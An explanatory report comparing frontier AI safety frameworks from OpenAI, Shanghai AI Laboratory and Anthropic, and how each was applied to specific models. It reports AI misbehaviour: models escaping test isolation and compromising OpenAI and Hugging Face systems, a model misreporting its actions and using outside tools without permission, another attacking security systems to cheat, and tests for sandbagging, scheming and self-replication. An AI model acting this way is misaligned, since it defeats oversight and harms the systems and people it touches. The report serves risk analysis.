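The required response is the weak part of the design. The framework makes a deep dive optional and sets no deadline for one. It also doesn't list the tests or their indicative thresholds, so outsiders can't tell from it which score should have triggered a review.

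The committee can't block a release either. OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive chooses, appoints the committee's members for one-year terms, makes the final decision and may act without the committee's advice. A committee of the board can review the decision, and the full board can reverse it.

### ChatGPT agent and GPT-5.3-Codex

In June 2025, OpenAI set out plans for stronger safeguards, more testing and work with outside experts because its models were approaching the High threshold in biology, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It released ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks on its own computer, in July.

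OpenAI's biology tests cover five stages of making a biological weapon, from the first idea to release. They include questions about fixing failed laboratory procedures. They also check how well a model uses tools, for example to order materials online, which matters more for an agent than for a chatbot that can only give advice. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Nobody had shown how much it would help a novice in a real laboratory, and this was also the main uncertainty about Claude Opus 4.

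OpenAI still rated the agent High and applied the safeguards for that rating. It trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, used automated monitors to check conversations, and prepared to ban users who tried to misuse the agent.

OpenAI also gave some notice of the cyber rating. In December 2025, *OpenAI*, a short Bloomberg item (Coulton, 2025), reported that the company was assuming new models could pose a High risk. Two months later it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High for cyber. Again it had no definitive evidence that the model had crossed the threshold but could not rule this out. The definition concerns attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets, and a practice network is an imperfect substitute for a company whose security staff are watching for intruders.

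Refusals are also more costly in this field because a defender looking for a flaw asks many of the same questions as an attacker. OpenAI therefore combined refusals and monitoring with a programme that gave vetted security workers fuller access. (The release also led to a legal complaint, which belongs with the American state laws below.)

OpenAI soon applied the precaution more widely. According to the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), GPT-5.4 Thinking, released that March, was the first general-purpose model with safeguards for High cyber capability. By August, OpenAI was describing a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, as High without calling the rating precautionary.

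Unlike Anthropic's policy, OpenAI's framework did not require either of the first two decisions. OpenAI's committee makes a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence, so it could have rated both models below High. It chose the cautious rating when the safeguards were already well advanced. A rule would matter more if safeguards were missing and caution meant a long delay.

### GPT-6 Astra reaches Critical

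On 7 August 2026, six months after GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model still in development. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring the model for risky actions during training and testing as well as in use.

OpenAI was already dealing with a serious incident that did not involve Astra. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes how its models, running with reduced safeguards during internal hacking tests, got around the controls meant to isolate them. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

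After the incident, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model tries tasks and earns rewards for good results. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds that its largest planned run stayed on hold for longer and that monitoring took roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it covered. If the monitors flagged a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff were expected to pause the work unless they could establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

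Astra went through both stages of testing. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, an automated test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Astra might have seen some of those flaws in training, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws during the test.

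Experts then set Astra to work on a well-defended browser and operating system, and it found previously unknown flaws in both. It combined the browser flaws into an attack that let it run commands on a computer when someone opened a web file. In the operating system, it gained full control from an ordinary user's account. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that the model was Critical. The definition of Critical refers to "many" hardened systems, but the company described expert results for one browser and one operating system, so it seems to have chosen the higher rating as a precaution while some doubt remained.

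OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release of GPT-6 Astra two days later, less than four weeks after the first warning. OpenAI had trained the model to refuse disallowed requests, and it refused 91.5% of them in a test of attempts to get around its cyber safeguards, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other filters and monitors had to catch the remaining 8.5%. OpenAI also limited the most advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers at first.

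Another test gave the models very hard or impossible hacking tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56% of runs, and Astra never did.

It is harder to say whether OpenAI followed its own rule. The framework required it to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. The framework also called for extra safeguards during development for any model *forecast* to reach Critical, so OpenAI's duty to act could begin before the September finding. OpenAI paused a good deal of work but continued smaller-scale training under stricter controls. If those controls counted as the safeguards standard it had not yet specified for Critical models, it followed the rule. But it wrote them when the model already existed, and on 18 August it was still planning the framework revision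 it had expected to finish before reaching Critical.

OpenAI had six months' warning between the High rating and the Hugging Face incident. In that time, it strengthened its defences against misuse with each release, but the incident exposed gaps in how it contained its own models.

### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported for the Wall Street Journal that the model was better than earlier ones at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But it was less honest than its predecessor about what it had or hadn't done, and more likely to go ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services when this might be unsafe.

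Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said in a statement that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). No published threshold matches that description. The Preparedness Framework sets capability thresholds but no minimum standard for alignment, which is how reliably a model behaves as people intend. The closest equivalent is one of its suggested arguments that a High model is safe, which is that the model has shown "sufficiently minimal indications" of deception or scheming, but someone must still judge what is sufficient.

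OpenAI had mentioned strengthening its alignment "thresholds" after the Hugging Face incident, so staff may have had internal scores to use. On the public evidence, though, OpenAI made a judgement to stop the model, mainly by comparing it with its predecessor. Suppose the old model misreported its actions in 2% of tasks and the new one did so in 5%. A rule that no model may be worse than the last would catch this, and it is easy to apply. But 2% may already have been too high, and the rule makes no allowance for the greater damage a more capable model can do each time it misbehaves.

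Relying on judgement has some merit here, since a fixed score gives developers an incentive to train models to pass the test. OpenAI also gave up a finished product through this decision, which is better evidence of restraint than the framework's text. However, the decision is a poor basis for predicting the next one, because outsiders do not know the scores or how close the model came to passing.

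On the day the news broke, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and investigations of misaligned behaviour. Ideally the documents would amount to safety cases, but OpenAI calls that standard an "aspirational north star" and was still working on a framework to turn the practices into rules. A company that followed the guidelines would have to defend its decision to continue a training run like GPT-6.1 Astra's, as well as its decision to release the model.

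OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, divides the company's controls into three stages: research, internal use and outside release. Alignment testing belongs to the second stage, so a model should undergo testing before employees use it widely. The most concrete additions concern research. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, OpenAI trains models without an internet connection and automatically stops a job if monitors detect that the model has gone online. Staff can also stop a research job, which ends the model's output within 35 seconds.

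The automatic stop resembles a reactor trip more than any capability test does, because it responds to something the model has done and doesn't require a committee to agree on what the event means. It would not have caught the problems with GPT-6.1 Astra, because a model can mislead its user without accessing the network.

### When a rival releases a dangerous model

OpenAI's framework also allows the company to lower its safeguard requirements in a field if another developer releases a High or Critical model there without comparable protection. OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk, acknowledge it publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

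The clause rests on marginal risk, which is the risk with a model available minus the risk without it. Suppose 100 people a year try to make a biological weapon, and a rival's unguarded model gives each a 1% chance of success. That is one expected success a year. OpenAI then weakens the safeguards on a slightly better model, all 100 switch to it, and the chance rises to 1.1%. The expected number of successes is now 1.1 a year, but the marginal risk is only 0.1. If the rival's model didn't exist and the chance without AI were 0.1%, the same release would add one expected success a year.

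The argument for the clause is that safeguards are worth their drawbacks only if they prevent harm. When attackers can easily use another model, strict filters on OpenAI's model stop few of them but still obstruct legitimate biologists and security workers, who may move to the less careful company. The argument is strongest when the rival has published its model's weights, because nobody can then recall the model.

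But attackers may not find OpenAI's model and the rival's interchangeable. OpenAI's might be more capable or easier to use, and the rival might repair its safeguards a month later. OpenAI would also be judging the effect of a change that benefits its own business. And small increases add up. If five companies each add 0.1 expected successful attacks a year, the total rises from 1 to 1.5, although each can call its own contribution minor.

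The requirement that OpenAI's safeguards remain more protective than the rival's slows this process but doesn't prevent it. If OpenAI's safeguards stop 99% of attacks and the rival's stop 50%, OpenAI could go down to 51% and still meet the requirement. Only the condition that overall risk not increase meaningfully would prevent this, and the framework doesn't define "meaningful". The framework also doesn't require board approval, whereas Anthropic's 2026 policy does when a risk report relies heavily on this kind of argument.

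Rivals' models can also affect a decision without the special clause. Whenever the Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", including other companies' High models and their protections. The framework does not require OpenAI to acknowledge this publicly. Rivals' progress cannot change a biology rating because of the 2021 comparison, but it can change how much protection a model with that rating receives.

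OpenAI accepted delays and did not cite the clause when it explained its handling of Astra in August and September. It has since called for "collective action among frontier labs", backed by governments, to control the pace of development. Common rules would weaken the case for the clause, since fewer companies could release a High model without safeguards.

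## Yellow lines and red lines at Shanghai AI Laboratory

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, published a safety framework in July 2025 with Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety. The framework calls its limits red lines and its caution thresholds yellow lines. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI wrote their policies for their own models, but the laboratory tested 18 models from seven other developers. None crossed a red line, but most were in the yellow zone for persuasion, and the developers did not have to act on the results.

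### Lines, zones and scenarios

The yellow line comes from *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024), which proposed it as a complement to policies such as Anthropic's. Models below the line would need only basic testing, while those above it would need more rigorous evidence of safety. The paper is named after the principle that safety should improve in step with capability, like a line rising at 45 degrees.

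*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), the study that accompanied the framework, describes how Shanghai AI Laboratory applied the idea. A red line is an intolerable outcome, and a yellow line is a concrete threat scenario that could contribute to it. In a hypothetical example, the red line might be an AI-run attack that blacks out a city, and the yellow line might be a model that can get a small gang into a power company's office network.

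The two lines create three zones. Developers can routinely deploy models in the green zone if they keep monitoring them. Models in the yellow zone need stronger safeguards and controlled deployment. Developers must suspend development, deployment or both for models in the red zone until they have reduced the risk.

The yellow line is a scenario, so the safety buffer has no obvious unit. In the invented biology test, the alert score and the limit are 15 points apart, and a company can at least try to estimate how fast models gain points. An office break-in is several steps short of a blackout, but nobody knows how many of those steps the next model will master at once.

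### From a threat to a test

The laboratory considers three things together when it draws the lines. The deployment environment is the setting in which the model runs and the resources it has there. The threat source is whoever or whatever would cause the harm, and the enabling capability is what the model must be able to do for the harm to occur.

For hacking, the laboratory described three environments: criminal servers hidden behind anonymising networks, a botnet of more than 50 machines, and a state operation run from shielded safe houses with its own store of undisclosed software flaws. The threat sources range from attackers who want to hit more targets at lower cost to state-sponsored groups. The capabilities include security knowledge, coding and reasoning.

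This is a sensible way to derive a warning sign from a harm, and it resembles the risk models that Koessler and colleagues recommend. But the laboratory leaves out much of the analysis when it turns it into a test. In the first hacking test, the attacker is a "semi-knowledgeable malicious actor" who uses the model against known flaws, and the environment is a practice computer loaded with hacking tools. A model could do badly on this test and still be useful to a state team that already knows of undisclosed flaws.

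In principle, the yellow lines follow from the red lines, but the tests depend partly on what was available. The first hacking test was an existing benchmark, and the laboratory's "safety score" for it is one minus the share of challenges the model solves. That score falls as a model gets better at hacking, but it doesn't identify the point at which the gang could get into the power company.

### Eighteen models in seven areas

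The laboratory finished testing on 10 July 2025. It called its boundaries preliminary and reached these conclusions:

| Risk area | What the tests looked for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Solving security challenges and carrying out attacks without help | All green |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Dangerous knowledge, and skill at correcting laboratory protocols | Yellow not ruled out for most models |
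| Persuasion and manipulation | Changing the opinions of people or other models | Most yellow |
| Deception and scheming | Lying under pressure, and underperforming on purpose | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Uncontrolled AI research | Secretly pursuing a different goal during development | All green |
| Self-replication | Copying itself to other machines without supervision | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
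| Collusion | Several AI agents committing fraud together | No zone assigned |

The laboratory did not assign collusion to a zone because collusion is a systemic risk, which can't be judged from one model's capability alone. It also warned that newer models were gradually getting lower safety scores for hacking, persuasion and collusion.

The first hacking test, CyBench, has 40 professional-level challenges in which a model must break into a system and find a hidden piece of text. Each model tried each challenge once, with up to three submissions and 30 messages. DeepSeek-R1 did best, solving 25%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o4-mini each solved 22.5%, while two of the smallest models solved none. Most of the solved challenges had taken the fastest human team less than 11 minutes, though one had taken 132 minutes.

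The laboratory built the second test, PACEBench, to be closer to a real attack. It includes nine real software flaws, three groups of machines that models must search for weaknesses, a chain of break-ins and two firewalls. Models had five attempts at each task, with up to 150 steps per attempt, and needed to succeed only once. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest with 41.7 out of 100, followed by o4-mini with 38.3. Models did much worse when secure machines were mixed in with vulnerable ones.

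Since every model was rated green, any yellow line expressed as a score would have to be above 25% on CyBench and 41.7 on PACEBench. DeepSeek-R1 came first on CyBench but scored only 13.3 on PACEBench, behind every proprietary model. As scores rose, the first model to cross a yellow line would therefore be DeepSeek-R1 if the line were set on CyBench, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet if it were set on PACEBench.

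### How much a green result proves

A green rating is supposed to rule out a dangerous level of ability, but these tests were not thorough enough to do that with much confidence. On 40 challenges attempted once each, a score of 25% has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. Scores also depend on the model's settings. Alibaba's Qwen-3-32b solved 5% of the CyBench challenges with its reasoning mode off and 17.5% with it on. If the yellow line had been 15%, the model would have been rated green with reasoning off and yellow with it on.

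The laboratory also accessed the proprietary models through their developers' ordinary interfaces. Anthropic could remove its own model's safeguards for the attack-planning trial, but an outside tester normally can't. If a model refused some tasks, its score would understate what it could do for someone who got around the refusals.

A bigger problem is that the study omitted two of the models most likely to have been in the yellow zone. According to its abstract, "all recent frontier AI models" are in the green and yellow zones, but the laboratory tested Claude Sonnet 4 and not Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had released that May with its stricter safeguards. It also tested Gemini 2.5 Flash and not Gemini 2.5 Pro, the first model to reach Google's cyber alert threshold.

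### Persuasion and biology

The persuasion result may reflect how the yellow line is defined more than the models' behavior. The study defines the danger as a significant shift in opinion, especially one achieved through unfair or hidden influence and against the person's interests, but it counts any significant shift as successful persuasion and manipulation. A chatbot that used accurate evidence to talk someone out of a conspiracy theory would therefore count as a success. The red line concerns harmful manipulation on a large scale, which would also require access to many people and some reason to deceive them.

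Stronger safeguards and controlled deployment would be a lot to require of nearly every chatbot just because it can change people's minds. A better design would call for a review at this level and reserve the more demanding measures for evidence of deception or mass use. The laboratory was still right to look at persuasion, which OpenAI had dropped from its framework a few months earlier.

In biology, Shanghai AI Laboratory could not rule out that most models were in the yellow zone, and it wanted detailed threat modelling and deeper assessment before claiming more. In the study's summary table, the test of correcting laboratory protocols is green, while the tests of dangerous knowledge fall between green and yellow. The green result is mildly reassuring, because correcting a protocol is closer to practical work than answering questions about a pathogen.

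The three zones have no rule for a model that might be in the yellow zone, so a developer could read the biology result as a reason to act or to wait for better tests. Anthropic's policy, by contrast, required added safeguards for Claude Opus 4 because of the same kind of doubt.

The knowledge tests also measured how readily a model refuses dangerous requests. Refusals reduce the risk from a model that people can use only through its developer, but 13 of the 18 models were open-weight (free for anyone to download), so users could remove the refusals.

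### Who had to respond

The laboratory had no power over the developers whose models it tested, and all 18 models were already available. A yellow rating came too late for controlled deployment of the 13 open-weight models, because their weights were already public. The study could at most influence how developers released their next models.

Voluntary commitments didn't fill the gap. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reported in 2025 that none of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them, and described compliance elsewhere as patchy. DeepSeek, whose model had the highest CyBench score, was absent from a second round of commitments.

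Outside testing has an advantage over the company policies because the laboratory had no product launch that depended on the results. The laboratory also gave competing models the same tests, which makes their ratings easier to compare.

### Later versions and open weights

The laboratory updated the study first, when Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) published version 1.5 in February with new assessments in five risk areas. The project's website, AI45Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, describes this version as an incremental update that covers more recent models and benchmarks.

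Version 2.0 of the framework followed in July 2026. It specifies red lines for hacking, biological and chemical risks, large-scale persuasion and loss of control (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*). For yellow models, it relies on checking who the users are, restricting the model's inputs and outputs, and overseeing where people deploy it, but none of these measures works once the weights are public.

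Tse and colleagues therefore adapted the scheme for open-weight models that approach the frontier. They wrote for Concordia AI and Z.AI, a Chinese developer that releases such models. They argue that an open-weight model should count as crossing a threshold at a lower level of capability, because the developer can't monitor its use and any attacker can modify it. They also say testers should measure what the model could do after a well-resourced attacker trained it further.

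Suppose such training adds ten points to a model's score on the invented biology test. A yellow line of 65% for a model available only through a company's interface would drop to 55% if the same model could be downloaded. It might need to be lower still, because one skilled team can remove the safeguards and share the result with everyone else. Tse and colleagues recommend a "holistic judgment" rather than a formula like this. That allows a developer to consider more of the relevant facts, but also makes it easier for the developer to reach the answer it wants.

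They add a fourth consideration, societal resilience, meaning how well a society can withstand and recover from the harm. A model crosses the threshold when the danger from the other three exceeds what society can absorb, so the same model could be acceptable in one place and not in another. This is awkward for open weights because a developer can't release them only to countries with good defences, so it would have to set the threshold for the least prepared country.

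The coloured zones have different meanings here. A green model can be released in full only if the risk would remain acceptable after someone maliciously retrained it. A yellow model gets a restricted or staged release, for instance to vetted researchers first. A red model stays unreleased until the developer evaluates it again. If a released model turns out to be red, the developer has to rely on others, such as the websites that host copies.

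In August 2026, citing the risk of misuse, Z.AI gave vetted security partners controlled access to GLM-5.3 before opening it more widely. It published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. This staged release was the closest any developer in these sources came to carrying out a yellow-zone response, and it predated the open-weight framework.

That same month, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* newsletter announced that several models had crossed a "key threshold" on its risk monitoring platform and that the platform's risk indices had risen severalfold. The platform uses its own index, so crossing its threshold doesn't show that those models passed one of the laboratory's yellow lines.

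### Graded risk in Chinese government guidance

China's government has a separate scheme with a similar name, the AI Safety Governance Framework. TC260, the national committee that writes cybersecurity standards, published it in 2024 and has revised it every September since. A Carnegie Endowment commentary (2025) says the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's most powerful internet and AI regulator, guided the project. The 2025 version introduced principles for grading AI risks, according to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards.

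TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) still has an appendix on grading. It covers a much wider range of problems than the laboratory's framework, sorting them into risks inherent in the technology, risks from its applications and secondary risks to society. It also warns that AI has begun to improve itself and that people may become unable to predict or control where this leads. Its stated purpose is to build consensus on good practice, and Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) described it the same way. Neither describes a duty to stop work when a model reaches a particular grade.

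Some people are involved in both schemes. *AI Safety in China #26* reports that Zhou Bowen, the laboratory's director, chairs a group whose vice-chairs come from state bodies, including the national computer emergency centre and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. Zhou called for anticipating frontier risks at the group's first meeting. TC260 also made the grading of AI applications a priority for 2026.

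The laboratory could use these links to get its yellow lines into national standards, but the schemes would still have to grade the same thing. A standard for applications might give a medical chatbot a higher risk grade than a customer service bot built on the same model, whereas the laboratory's zones mostly concern what the model itself could help someone do. TC260 also issued guidelines in September 2025 for grading AI security incidents, as *AI Safety in China #23* describes, but those grades apply only after an incident has happened.

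## Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research

Anthropic's policy sets a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. On 10 November 2026, the company announced that it had met this threshold because of what it expected from future models. Five days earlier, METR had argued in a review that Anthropic's models might already have crossed it in July, although the company had reported that they were just short of it.

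### Replacing researchers or doubling progress

Version 3.4 of the policy took effect on 8 July 2026. Its threshold covers AI that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields such as weapons, energy and AI. For now Anthropic tests only whether models could do this in AI research, which it thinks suits current models best and is the easiest field to assess. Faster AI progress could also bring forward every other danger the policy covers.

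Anthropic can cross the threshold in two ways. One is replacement, where its models could do the work of all its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, meaning no more than five times the cost of employing them. If those employees cost $1 billion a year, AI that did their work for $4 billion a year would count.

The other is a doubling of the rate of progress. Anthropic must "observe or expect" AI capabilities to improve twice as fast as they would without much help from AI. The new rate must also be double the fastest rate the company sustained over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much to research. Finally, it must be plausible that automated research, rather than more staff or computing power, explains a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to bring further acceleration.

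### Why 9x becomes 81x

In Anthropic's example, computing power triples in a year and better algorithms make each unit of it three times as useful, so effective compute grows 9x. Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two such years into one. Because growth compounds, effective compute would then grow 81x (9 × 9) in a year rather than 18x.

Researchers would have to become much more than twice as productive to achieve this. If computing power still only triples, algorithms have to supply the remaining 27x, which is three years of algorithmic progress at the old pace. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, adds that researchers also need computing power for their experiments. In a simple economic model where labour and experiments matter equally, the pace of discovery rises with the square root of the labour, so tripling the pace would take nine times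 the labour.

Doubling the labour, by contrast, would make algorithms improve only 1.4 times as fast. Effective compute would grow about 14x in the year, which is roughly a fifth faster than before by the policy's definition.

Cotra estimates that labour must rise by a factor of four to nine at first, and perhaps ten by now, because the easiest discoveries are made first. In October, Anthropic's staff put their own speed-up at about twelvefold, which fits her estimate surprisingly well. But that figure came from informal emoji polls on Slack, and METR treated it as very loose evidence. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports an eightfold rise in lines of code per engineer per day, but warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

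### How the wording changed

In October 2024, Anthropic added a threshold for AI systems that could significantly advance AI development. The company also thought such systems might give early warning that AI could automate research in other fields. In the same revision, it turned its old threshold for self-replication into a "checkpoint", which was effectively a caution threshold. If a model reached the checkpoint, Anthropic would test it more and prepare stronger safeguards faster, but the safeguards would not start automatically.

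In March 2025, Anthropic split the AI research threshold into two levels. The lower was the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research, and the higher was the ability to cause a dramatic acceleration. Version 3.4 no longer includes the lower level.

Anthropic revised the test in April 2026, calling that month's changes mostly clarifications, and again in July. The July revision addressed a case in which growth in effective compute would have slowed from 9x a year to 3x without AI, but AI tools keep it at 9x. In this case, AI has doubled the rate of progress compared with what it would have been, but the company is moving no faster than before. Anthropic decided that this did not meet the threshold, because AI might just keep offsetting the slowdown. It wanted the threshold to capture the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI keeps speeding up the development of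 better AI, and admitted that this had "proven difficult to operationalize".

The reasoning is sound, but the change came a week before the cut-off date for Anthropic's next assessment of whether it had crossed the threshold. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, found the new wording harder to parse but acceptable, and worried more that a company whose model crosses a threshold in an apparently harmless way will change the threshold or find another way to ignore the result. Nothing suggests that the July wording decided the August result, since the dispute that followed was about a rise in the overall pace, which also counts under the new wording.

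### The August report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covered the company's models as of 15 July. One of them, labelled Model 2, was for internal use only. It scored 62.8% on a test of how well it could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, against 50.3% for Claude Mythos 5. But on an overall index of capability it was only 1.5 points ahead, a lead Mowshowitz estimated at about a month of progress.

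Anthropic concluded that it had not crossed the threshold, though SiliconANGLE reported that it was "less confident in this assessment" than before. The public and private versions of its report gave different impressions. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the public version stated that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the overall acceleration might plausibly have exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

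The policy's question covers what Anthropic expects as well as what is happening now, so "not yet" was a poor answer, though it fairly summarized the company's best guess about the present. Anthropic put its acceleration at just under a factor of two and planned to give its researchers better models within months, so it needed a reason not to expect acceleration to reach two.

The burden of proof had also moved. Under the 2024 policy, Anthropic had to show that a model was sufficiently far below a threshold, and it put stronger safeguards on Claude Opus 4 because it could not show this. An estimate of 1.97 against a threshold of 2 would easily have failed that test. Version 3.4 counts the AI research threshold as met only if Anthropic determines that it has been, so the company now benefits when the evidence is unclear.

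### METR's estimate

METR had begun examining Anthropic that August. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, which spent eleven weeks reviewing internal data on test scores, training compute, staffing and AI use, and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the analysis. The team saw scores for unreleased models but did not ask for or receive a chance to try them.

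METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November 2026. Most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence was AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score.

| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
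|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2x, though 1.3x or 3x would not have surprised it |
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9x, with a 95% interval of 1.5x to 2.8x |
| AECI, other ways of analysing the data | 1.1x to 2.9x |
| AECI, with other developers' models included | 1.4x |

The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR got the wider range by changing its assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. METR suggested that the score may have dropped to 1.4x either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

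Including unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7x, in an earlier Anthropic system card, to about 1.9x. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at public models could argue for a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview with no lasting change in pace. The internal models make that argument hard to maintain.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It thought factors other than AI had probably mattered a good deal in late 2025, but guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. The policy requires only that a substantial contribution from AI be plausible, and METR's estimate is well above that. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from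 rising further over the next year.

These figures are close to the policy's threshold, but they don't establish whether Anthropic had crossed it. If the pace of progress rose from 1 to 2 and AI supplied 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would have been 1.2. The policy compares the actual pace with the pace Anthropic would expect without much help from AI, and 2 is only about 1.7 times 1.2. The historical comparison is also uncertain. METR used an average over nineteen months that included a relatively slow stretch, while the policy uses the fastest sustained pace. If the index had risen by 10 points a year on average but by 12 in its fastest sustained stretch, a new pace of 19 points a year would be 1.9 times the average but only 1.6 times the fastest sustained pace.

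METR also limited its finding to well-specified tasks, whereas the policy refers to capabilities in aggregate. A summary of the AP (2026) report omitted this limit, saying only that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions and tell readers where a redaction mattered, but could not reveal the redacted content. The redacted material included its reasons for attributing most of the current acceleration to AI, according to Cotra, and its analysis of possible bottlenecks, according to Mowshowitz.

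Anthropic told METR that it wanted to remove confidential information that could "accelerate other AI developers". This reason is plausible, since an account of how a company doubled its pace would help anyone who wanted to do the same, but METR recorded it without endorsing it. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR warned that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

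### What METR meant by an "early warning threshold"

On the same day, METR published a separate review of the August report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time".

Version 3.4 has no threshold with that name. It sets one threshold for AI research, and Anthropic had only suggested that earlier ones might be worth adding, so METR was almost certainly referring to the doubling test. METR's complaint about the August report supports this reading, because it argued that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The phrase fits the test because progress can double well before AI can replace a research staff, so a doubling is a warning that replacement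 may be coming.

METR was therefore not suggesting that the July models could run Anthropic's research alone or were likely to cause a catastrophe. It said only that it was plausible the models had crossed the threshold, though some readers took this as a stronger claim. Its estimate of a twofold pace was for October, three months later. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence, went further and concluded from the public paper that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

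The finding also shows that the line is no longer what Anthropic first described. The policy presents it as a capability threshold, at which developers across the industry ought to have extremely strong protections, but METR treated it as a caution threshold, which a company can cross while the risk is still low.

### The November determination

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, which requires a filing called an S-1. In the version Cotra cited on 6 November, Anthropic told investors it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November it introduced Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from Mythos 5.2 as low, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

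The next day, Anthropic stated in its amended S-1 that it had met the threshold. It based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

The policy allows this because either observing or expecting a doubling is enough. The wording let Anthropic accept that it had met the threshold without accepting METR's suggestion that it might have done so in July. The wording is also consistent with the low risk rating for Mythos 5.2, because Anthropic did not have to conclude that any model already in use had crossed the threshold.

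### What the crossing triggers

The main fixed consequence of crossing the threshold is now outside review. Crossing it does not stop training or release, and version 3.0 dropped Anthropic's commitment to pause unilaterally. At least one outside reviewer must examine a Risk Report if it covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes is over the AI research threshold, and if the report's redactions would prevent a reader from judging its conclusions.

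The organisation conducting this review can have no financial interest in Anthropic, and its reviewers can have no close personal relationships there. The Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the choice of organisation. Reviewers receive the report within a week of the board, with only legally necessary redactions, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. They assess the report's reasoning, the level of risk, and whether the redactions are justified. They cannot publish confidential information, so readers might still have to take their word for the most important evidence, as with METR's paper.

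It is unclear whether a determination based on future models would require outside review, because the duty to seek review depends on whether the report covers a highly capable model. If only future models are expected to double the pace, Anthropic could argue that its current models are not highly capable and that its next report needs no outside review. That would defeat the purpose of including forecasts in the threshold, and Anthropic could rule it out by adding a sentence to the policy.

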